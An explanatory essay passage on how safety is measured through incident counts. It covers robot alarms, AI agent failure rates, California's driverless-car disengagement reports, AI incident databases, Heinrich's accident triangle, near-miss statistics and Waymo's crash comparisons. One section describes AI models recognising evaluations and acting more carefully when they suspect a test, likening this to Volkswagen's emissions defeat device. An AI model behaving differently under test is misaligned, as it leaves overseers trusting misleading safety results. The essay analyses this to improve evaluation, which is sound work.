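An operator could defend each of these choices. Merging alarms stops one stuck sensor from being counted as fifty events. A higher threshold spares staff from trivial alarms, though it also lowers the monitor's sensitivity. Idle hours belong in the exposure if an idle robot can cause harm, for example by catching fire while charging. The comparison is misleading when the operator changes a rule between two periods and presents the resulting difference as progress. An operator who has kept the original alarms can avoid this by recalculating the earlier figure under the new rule.

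Merging events matters most when one cause affects many machines. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a power cut in December 2025 that put out traffic signals in San Francisco and left Waymo's driverless cars stopped on the roads. Someone studying how often such a cause arises would count one event, while someone studying how often cars block traffic would count every stopped car.

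An operator can also choose the reporting period after seeing the results. Suppose anomalies occur at a constant average rate of three a quarter. The best quarter of each year will have about 1.4 anomalies on average, so an operator who publicises only that quarter will, on average, report less than half the true rate, even if it counts every anomaly in that quarter correctly.

### A better rate from easier work

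A combined rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an AI agent fails on 1 in 1,000 easy tasks and 10 in 1,000 hard ones. In the first year, customers give it equal numbers of each. In the second year, they give it mostly easy tasks, perhaps because they have learned not to trust it with hard ones. Its combined failure rate falls, even though it still fails just as often on each kind of task.

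| | Easy tasks (failures) | Hard tasks (failures) | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50,000 (50) | 50,000 (500) | 5.5 |
| Second year, same agent | 90,000 (90) | 10,000 (100) | 1.9 |
| Second year, agent 50% worse at both | 90,000 (135) | 10,000 (150) | 2.9 |

The overall failure rate falls by about two-thirds although the agent has not changed. Even if an update had made the agent 50% worse at both kinds of task, the rate would have fallen by almost half.

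The operator can remove this effect by applying the second year's failure rates to the first year's mix. The unchanged agent then scores 5.5 again, and the worse one 8.25. To do this, the operator must have recorded each task's difficulty in the same way in both years. The adjustment can't correct for changes within a category, such as hard tasks becoming less hard.

Customers did experience fewer failures per task, but the lower rate is misleading when a developer uses it as evidence that the agent improved.

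### What counted as a disengagement

California's disengagement reports had most of these problems. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing driverless cars to file them each year. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the US public's only standardised measure of the technology.

California required companies to report disengagements but had no standard way of counting them. Its regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgement, and The Robot Report, a robotics news site, noted that the state left each company to decide what counted. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations later described the old rule more broadly, as covering any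 deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

In mid-2018, Apple changed which disengagements it reported. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), its cars drove 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018. Drivers took over 40,198 times and the software handed back control 36,359 times, or about one disengagement every third of a mile. From July 2018, Apple reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a crash or a breach of traffic rules. It counted 28 in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

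The second figure is about 6,200 times as good as the first. The cars may also have improved, but a jump that large from one period to the next must come almost entirely from the counting rule.

Apple's later figures are hard to interpret too. It reported a disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 (64 in 7,544 miles) and every 145 miles in 2020 (130 in 18,805 miles). Fortune (2021) took the change as a sign of better technology, but if the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in ten. The earlier fall from 2,005 miles to 118 is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the cars became 17 times worse. Apple may have changed its counting rule again or chosen harder routes, and the totals don't show which.

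### Cautious drivers and harder streets

The number also depended on the safety driver. 4brad's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, a blog post about an early set of reports, explains that companies typically told drivers to take over if they had any doubts. Drivers and companies differed in what they counted as a doubt.

Suppose two companies test identical cars. One company's drivers take over at the first sign of trouble, about every 500 miles. The other company's drivers wait until a crash looks likely and take over every 5,000 miles. The second company reports a figure ten times better, even though its tests are more dangerous. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer.

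Google, whose driverless-car project became Waymo, tried to separate necessary takeovers from cautious ones. It replayed each disengagement in a simulator and counted it as a real incident only if the car would have hit something. This is a sensible way to learn from takeovers, but the accuracy of the count depends on how well the simulator predicts what other road users would have done.

A plain count also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, the driving system in a Pony.ai test car shut down because of a rounding error, and the car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. Both that shutdown and a driver taking over early to pass roadworks would add one to the total.

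The route also matters, since city streets with pedestrians are much harder than motorways. A company could improve its rate by moving its tests to motorways, just as the agent's failure rate fell when its customers gave it easier tasks.

### Why nobody could rank the companies

In *Beyond disengagements and miles*, Lampinen compares three companies' figures for one year and asks whether Lyft's cars were less safe than the others. Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Cruise 0.082 and Lyft 38.8. Lyft's rate was about 500 times Waymo's, but Apple's rate changed by a factor of 6,200 when Apple changed its counting rule. These figures therefore can't establish that Lyft's cars were less safe, although they may well have been.

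Waymo (2019) presented the 50% drop in its own rate in 2018 as progress. By 2020, companies that filed the reports were questioning the value of the data, according to Claims Journal.

When the California DMV released its 2025 disengagement data in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, still used the data that way. Its press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, compared Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement with 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox.

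The reports also left out cars in commercial service, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit. Waymo's 3.3 million test miles in 2025 were therefore a small and unrepresentative part of its driving. If a company moves its most reliable operations into commercial service and keeps testing in new places, its reported rate can get worse even though its fleet as a whole improves.

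Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. The change is too large to be due to chance, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could still explain it.

### The rules since April 2026

The DMV proposed new regulations in April 2025, revised them twice and announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations end disengagement reports and instead require companies to report their mileage, any crashes and the following events.

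| Event | Definition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and commercial service |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |

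The DMV accepted the companies' argument that, of the measures it was considering, disengagements had the weakest connection with safety because many were routine. Under the new rule, a purely precautionary takeover no longer counts, which removes the penalty for cautious drivers. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires companies to report every system failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so a company can't use a simulator to filter its count as Google did.

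Companies still have some discretion. When a driver takes over just before a possible mistake, the company has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or being careful. The hard-braking rule leaves much less room for judgement because the car's instruments can measure the braking. But after comments on its draft, the DMV limited the rule to faster roads, where it considered unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. A company that moved its testing to 25 mph streets would have fewer reportable events per mile even if its cars braked just as hard.

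The new figures also aren't comparable with the old ones. A fall from 200 disengagements to 20 system failures wouldn't show whether the system had improved, because the second count leaves out most of what the first included. Companies would have to apply both definitions to the same miles for a while to show how the two counts are related.

### Counts of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents have no agreed exposure at all. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In symbols, the relationship is

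recorded incidents = share reported × amount of use × harm per use.

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 300 the next. If use doubled and the share of incidents reported rose by half because journalists had become more interested, those two changes account for the whole increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), and harm per use has not changed.

In their framework, the analyst first asks how many harmful events occur in a given period among a stated group with a stated kind of exposure. The analyst then estimates harm and use separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

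The trends in use and harm per use determine a harm's category. A harm is escalating if both are rising, mitigating if use is rising but harm per use is falling, concentrating if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and receding if both are falling.

Mengesha and colleagues study conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm, and ask how often a chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised many cases at once. An AI model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase measures how much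 more dangerous a conversation had become.

The framework compares trends because a constant share of unreported cases cancels out. In the example with 300 incidents, the share changed, so an analyst who assumed it was constant would wrongly conclude that harm per use had risen by 50%.

Rough estimates can also leave the direction of a trend unclear. Suppose harm appears to have tripled while use doubled, but each of the four estimates (harm and use, before and after) could be wrong by a factor of three either way, as a 95% range. Under the framework's error model, the chance that harm per use rose is only a little over 60%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore report a probability for each category and allow "unclassifiable" as an answer.

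In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They state that the registry can't provide failure rates, because it has no exposure data and its records are a selection of what people chose to disclose.

Real harm occurred in 184 of the records, or 38%. That percentage depends mainly on who was reporting. Among 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations, only 5 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall without any agent becoming safer.

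A single website can change the measured rate of harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. The largest source, a website, contributed 75 of these records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding it raises the rate to 31%.

The same effect makes autonomy look more dangerous than the data can establish. Real harm occurred in 54% of these records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for assistants, but a much larger share of the autonomous group's records came from actual use. Kumar and colleagues also warn against using capture-recapture, which would estimate the number of undisclosed events from duplicate reports, because their sources overlap and are not random samples.

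The registry is still useful for checking what a safety test leaves out. For example, it contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker, while all 1,054 cases in one widely used agent test involve an attack.

### Tests that the system recognises

A failure rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. The laboratory results were accurate but a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

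An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to. Recent models often consider that they may be under evaluation, and a model that has learned what evaluators reward may behave more carefully when it considers this possibility.

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 of the tasks it classifies as tests and on 20 in 10,000 of the others. If it classifies half of the test tasks as tests, its measured failure rate is 10.5 in 10,000. A later version classifies 80% of them as tests, and its measured rate falls to 4.8 in 10,000. If neither version classifies any task in real use as a test, both fail on 20 in 10,000 tasks there. The measured rate more than halved because the later version was better at recognising tests.

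A model may mention a possible test without acting on the suspicion, so the share of tests with such mentions doesn't measure the error. Comparing tests that aroused suspicion with those that didn't is also unreliable, because the tasks may differ. Evaluators can learn more by running the same task with and without the details that make it look artificial, but they may not remove every clue, and the model may act on suspicions it doesn't mention.

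### When the count decides something

People have more reason to change a count when it determines whether a product is released, a company may expand or a manager gets a bonus. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. They can change the count without falsifying anything, by making any of the choices in the robot example.

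California's new rules create such a reason, because a company that wants to change the operating limits of its driverless test cars must now report the previous year's system failures with its application.

The companies also helped choose what the state counts. They collectively opposed expanding disengagement reports and argued for reporting system failures instead, and the DMV agreed. Their argument was sound, because the old count did discourage caution, but they also had an interest in a rule that would record fewer events. Apple's motive is also unclear from the figures, because its narrower rule produced a far better result and was arguably more relevant to safety.

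On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had withheld evidence by pausing a video of the crash before the dragging. The crash would count as one event with or without that footage, but leaving out the dragging would make it look less serious.

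Defenders of targets reply that fixed definitions and outside audits leave little room for such changes. California has adopted some of both. Companies must use standard reporting forms, and the DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a system failure. Another approach is to record every merge, as Kumar and colleagues do, so that anyone can check how 602 candidates became 487 records. These measures would expose unannounced changes of definition like those in the robot example.

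Audits are less effective at catching changes in behaviour that lower the count without breaking the metric's definition. If hard braking is defined as 5 m/s² or more, a developer could tune a car to brake just below that, and its hard-braking count would fall to zero. The car might be driving more smoothly, or it might be braking too gently to avoid a pedestrian. An auditor who checked every entry against the definition would find nothing wrong, and would need a second measure, such as collisions, to tell the two apart.

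Auditors also need evidence that doesn't come from the company. Police officers in California can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, which creates a record the company didn't write. However, after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.

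## Do frequent minor anomalies predict rare serious harm?

Even a complete and honest count of anomalies may be a poor predictor of accidents. Operators count minor events largely because serious ones are too rare to measure. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. A fleet that crashes once per million miles would have to drive about 96 million miles to record that many crashes, but only 96,000 miles to record that many hard-braking events if they happen once per thousand miles. The shorter test helps estimate crash risk only if hard braking and crashes rise and fall together. People often assume they do because they expect both to have the same causes.

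### The accident triangle

The best-known version of the assumption that minor anomalies predict serious harm comes from Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. For every major injury, he reported 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) traces two claims to this work: that minor and serious incidents occur in a stable ratio, and that they have similar causes.

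Nobody can check the original ratio because Heinrich's data are no longer available. Yorio and Moore cite several later studies that found a proportional ratio, and one in healthcare that found no fixed ratio. Some studies found that minor and serious incidents have the same causes, while others found different causes.

Yorio and Moore used US mining records from 2000 to 2012 to test a weaker claim, that a workplace with more minor incidents is more likely to have a death the following year. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reported the results for 27,466 mines, which had 668 fatal events. The table shows how many times more likely a fatal event became.

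| Mine's record in the previous year | Unadjusted | Adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Each extra injury without lost or restricted days | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each extra injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each extra permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Over 100 lost or restricted days, compared with none | 17.34 | 2.69 |

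Large mines have more minor injuries and more deaths than small ones because more people work there, so adjusting for hours worked removes most of the association between minor injuries and deaths. The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect, so Moore and colleagues treat the unadjusted and adjusted estimates as upper and lower bounds.

Causes differed greatly by severity. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but 0.4% of near misses. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. Handling materials was the leading cause of injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, at 34%, but was not among the ten leading causes of death.

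Part of this mismatch comes from which events mines must report. They must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but they don't have to report a truck narrowly missing a worker, so a mine could have such near misses every day and record none of them.

The mining results are a good reason to inspect mines with many lost days first, but much weaker evidence that preventing minor injuries would prevent deaths.

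### When a fix removes only the minor events

Suppose an AI agent that manages customers' files has two faults. One makes it send badly formatted requests, which usually fail harmlessly. The other makes it misread permissions, which occasionally leads it to delete a customer's data.

| Fault | Minor anomalies a year | Serious failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted requests | 2,700 | 0.1 |
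| Misread permissions | 300 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1.0 |

The developers fix the formatting fault because it causes most of the anomalies. Minor anomalies fall by 90%, and the mean time between anomaly events becomes ten times as long. Serious failures fall by only 10%, from 1.0 to 0.9 a year. Applying the old ratio of 3,000 minor anomalies to 1 serious failure would have given an estimate of 0.1 a year.

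The developers did nothing wrong, and the system became slightly safer, but it would be a mistake to use the tenfold improvement as an estimate of the reduction in serious failures. They could instead sort anomalies by cause and separately track those that could lead to serious harm.

### Leading and lagging measures on the road

Road safety researchers have studied these substitutes for crash counts in most detail. Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) distinguish lagging from leading measures in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND report written after Uber asked for help. Lagging measures record harm, such as crashes, injuries and deaths, while leading measures record driving behaviour that correlates with harm, such as traffic violations, driving too close to others, and disengagements. They say that any measure should be valid, reliable, feasible to collect and hard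 to manipulate.

A leading measure that predicts crashes by human drivers may not predict crashes by driverless cars. People who break traffic rules, especially by failing to give way, are more likely to crash later. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that researchers only assume the same is true of driverless cars. Carelessness can lead a person both to run red lights and to crash, but a car's software may obey every light and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport research organisation TRL, thinks there is too little data from driverless cars to show which behaviours predict their collisions. Simpson adds that "near miss" has no widely accepted definition.

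Time to collision is one way to define a near miss precisely. It is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current course and speed. If two cars are 20 metres apart and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. A low value doesn't show who created the danger, so a driverless car that other drivers often cut off will have many low values even if it responds well every time.

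Hard braking is easier to record, because a car or phone can measure it without tracking anyone else. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

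The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The regression coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the rate of hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. A formula for predicting crashes from hard braking in one state would therefore be badly wrong in the other.

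The study compares roads, so it can help a city find dangerous junctions. It doesn't show that a car becomes safer when its developer makes it brake hard less often. The braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so the study also didn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes.

The location of hard braking can also matter. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, which found a strong association between rear-end crashes and hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. An operator who combined all hard braking into one count would lose this information about location.

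### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory can estimate crashes without assuming a fixed ratio of minor events to crashes. Researchers have also used it to forecast language models' riskiest prompts. For crashes, Farah and Azevedo (2017) explain in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* that the method uses the variation in how close vehicles come to each other and needs no crash records. One common version has five steps.

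1. Record the lowest time to collision in each encounter between vehicles. A crash has a value of zero.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it. Suppose a camera records 200 of these in 1,000 hours.
3. Let *y* be the number of seconds by which an encounter falls below the threshold. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold for many kinds of data:

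   P(*Y* > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the spread of the values, and ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. A crash corresponds to *y* = 1.5, the point at which the time to collision reaches zero. If σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the chance that a close encounter is a crash is (1 − 0.75)^5, or 1 in 1,024. At 200 close encounters per 1,000 hours, there are 1,752 in a year of 8,760 hours, which gives about 1.7 crashes a year.

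With these values, 24% of the close encounters get below 1 second and 3% get below half a second. The 1,000 hours of camera footage can test those predictions, but not the last part of the curve, from the closest near miss to an actual crash.

Small errors in ξ greatly change the crash forecast. If σ stays at 0.4 but ξ is −0.25 instead of −0.2, the forecast falls from 1.7 crashes a year to one every 37 years. If ξ is −0.3, the formula gives crashes a probability of zero. A new fit would also change σ, which would offset part of the difference. But with 200 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, so the data could hardly distinguish −0.2 from −0.25.

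*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) applied four statistical models to 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, filmed over four hours in Athens. The estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.90 crashes a year. The paper's preferred model matched the recorded rate of 0.57, but this doesn't confirm the model, because the paper used the recorded crashes to convert the model's probabilities into a yearly rate.

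### Checking the forecasts against recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, forecast crashes at five junctions in Leeds from simulated near misses, without using crash records. They simulated the traffic with a driving model trained on real traffic and applied extreme value theory to the near misses. They then compared the forecasts with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023, which ranged from 0.33 to 2.67 a year.

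Fitting each of five simulation runs separately and averaging the results produced forecasts within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. Pooling the runs before fitting did so at only three. Counting the simulation's own crashes gave absurd results, from none at some junctions to 47,304 a year at another.

The intervals were so wide that guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. At a junction with 3 crashes in three years, for example, the interval ran from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. The published formula also omits the multiplication by the number of close encounters in step 5, so its forecasts should be too low. The study shows that realistic simulated near misses are more useful than simulated crashes, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

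Studies of real traffic have had mixed results. *Opposing-through crash risk forecasting* (2025) used 97 hours of video from junctions with traffic lights, and its average estimates fell within the 95% limits for observed crashes. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes an earlier study of freeway lane changes in which the estimates had a relatively high error.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. In most near misses, somebody notices the danger and brakes or swerves. A sleeping driver or a car with frozen software does neither. Crashes without any evasive action may therefore be much more common than a curve fitted to near misses would predict.

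### Indicators that test a safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses minor events differently. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Developers attach safety performance indicators to claims in that argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value and a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the associated claim is false.

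A single breach of a safety claim can therefore matter more than a good average. Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a car always stops safely if its main computer fails. If one car keeps going after its computer fails, the claim is false, even if the fleet has an excellent crash rate. The developer then has to find out what was wrong with the system or the argument, rather than just add one event to a total.

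A single incident doesn't always breach a safety claim, because some claims allow a certain number. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A fleet whose true rate exactly matches that budget still has a 10% chance of at least one incident in the first 10 million kilometres. It has only a 0.5% chance of two or more, so a second incident would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

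Koopman also advises developers to measure how often a system uses its fallback mechanisms and how often these work. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car needs an emergency stop 10 times per million hours and that 99% of these stops succeed. That gives 0.1 failed stops per million hours. If the car actually needs 100 stops in that time and only 90% succeed, 10 fail, a hundred times as many as the developer assumed. An operator who counted only the stops would see the tenfold increase in stops but miss the tenfold increase in their failure rate.

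Indicators can't test everything in a safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, warn that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. A large safety case also has too many claims for developers to create an indicator for each one.

### Converting indicators into risk

A breached indicator shows that a claim is false, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center address this by linking indicators to a model of how accidents happen. The model combines the probability of each initial problem with the probability that each safeguard against it works.

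The paper's example, which uses invented numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using cameras. If the runway markings are obscured, a safeguard should switch off the camera-based system. If the aircraft still strays too far from the centre line, emergency braking should keep it on the runway.

The switch-off safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the cameras stay in control for longer, to free the runway sooner, and the safeguard fails 4 times in 10 taxi runs. Together with the tests, that makes 30 successes in 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. With both estimates updated, the modelled risk of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs.

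The operator next allows the aircraft to stray further before it brakes. The modelled risk rises to 24 per 100,000 taxi runs, 15 times the original. An operator who waited for an accident would probably not notice the increase, because even at that rate there is a 79% chance of no accident in 1,000 runs. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift".

The calculation makes the link between minor events and harm explicit, so that others can challenge it. But its result depends on the model, which can't include hazards nobody has thought of. The example also uses little data. The safeguard's estimated success rate fell by 4 percentage points, but each of the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Denney and Pai use only the averages in their model and leave this uncertainty to future work.

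### Testing a proxy

A minor event is a useful proxy for serious harm only if it predicts later harm in new data. Researchers should fix the forecasting rule before they see the outcomes, and check that it predicts harm better than exposure alone. The mining study comes close, because it used each year's incidents to predict the next year's deaths. A stricter test would apply the fitted model to years after 2012. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 highly recommends continually comparing the predictions of leading measures with later results and recalibrating the measures.

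The proxy also has to rise and fall with harm when developers change the system. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, further training of a simulated driverless car made the monitor's successful interventions rarer in heavy traffic, but crashes became more frequent. Even if the intervention rate had been a good proxy for crashes in the earlier version, anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that further training had made the car safer.

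Checking this requires data on many of the rare events that the proxy was meant to replace. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes before an update and 10 over the same distance afterwards. If the crash rate had not changed, the later period would still have 10 or fewer of the 30 crashes about 5% of the time. Developers can get more data by combining many updates and fleets, or by including minor crashes. Including minor crashes means assuming that they respond to a change in the same way as fatal ones, which is the assumption behind Heinrich's triangle.

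Finally, the proxy has to cover the serious hazards. Developers can list the ways the system could cause severe harm and check which indicator would warn of each. For the file-managing agent, a count of badly formatted requests does not warn of deleted data, even if it accurately predicts other faults. Ratiu and colleagues also propose an indicator that records every loss that occurred without a breach of any lower-level indicator. This would reveal a gap in coverage only after the gap had caused harm.

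## What do driverless-car crash figures show?

Driverless taxis are a good test of how far outsiders can trust a stated safety rate. The largest fleet has driven far enough to have had hundreds of crashes. Outsiders can check part of its record against police files and the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Deciding what counts as a crash also takes less judgement than deciding what counts as a disengagement. But any comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes each set of records includes.

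### Waymo's comparison over 271 million miles

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody in the driver's seat. The rates below are per million miles.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
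| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the figures imply 3 crashes instead of 58, and the interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo calculates its own intervals with standard exact methods for counts, which also account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

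Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It takes these crashes from its reports to NHTSA. For serious injuries, it requests the police report and counts the crash if police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. When the police report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo lists the outcome as unknown. If two crashes with unknown outcomes were in fact serious, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 91%.

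The reduction varies greatly by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo divides the number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes by official estimates of miles driven. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

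Counting vehicles instead of crashes matters because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, so it should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. Using the rate per crash would make the human drivers in this example look twice as safe.

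Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for location. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 5. Waymo makes this correction using small areas of each city. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

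The overall result depends heavily on San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%. In Los Angeles, the reduction is 65%.

The total also combines many versions of the software. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction over 220 million miles, so the newest miles were probably about as safe as the earlier ones. But a bad update would change a cumulative figure only slowly. If the injury crash rate had doubled during the last 5 million miles, the reduction would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.8%. Waymo says that dividing the data more finely would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each release separately before using it.

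### An outside check over 50 million miles

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with 1,692 reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases off public roads, cases where a person was driving, and cases that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car. That left 736 with usable descriptions.

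The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police. They ignored the cost of the car's exposed sensors, which a light bump can break. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted 159 crashes as reportable, including 79 they marked only as "maybe". Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of the 159.

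The crash rates for human drivers come from police-recorded crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years, again excluding freeways. Rates are per million miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
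| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Applying the human drivers' rate in each area to Waymo's miles there gives a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the overall reduction.

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The result was "3% higher", but with one fewer crash it would have been "48% lower". Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

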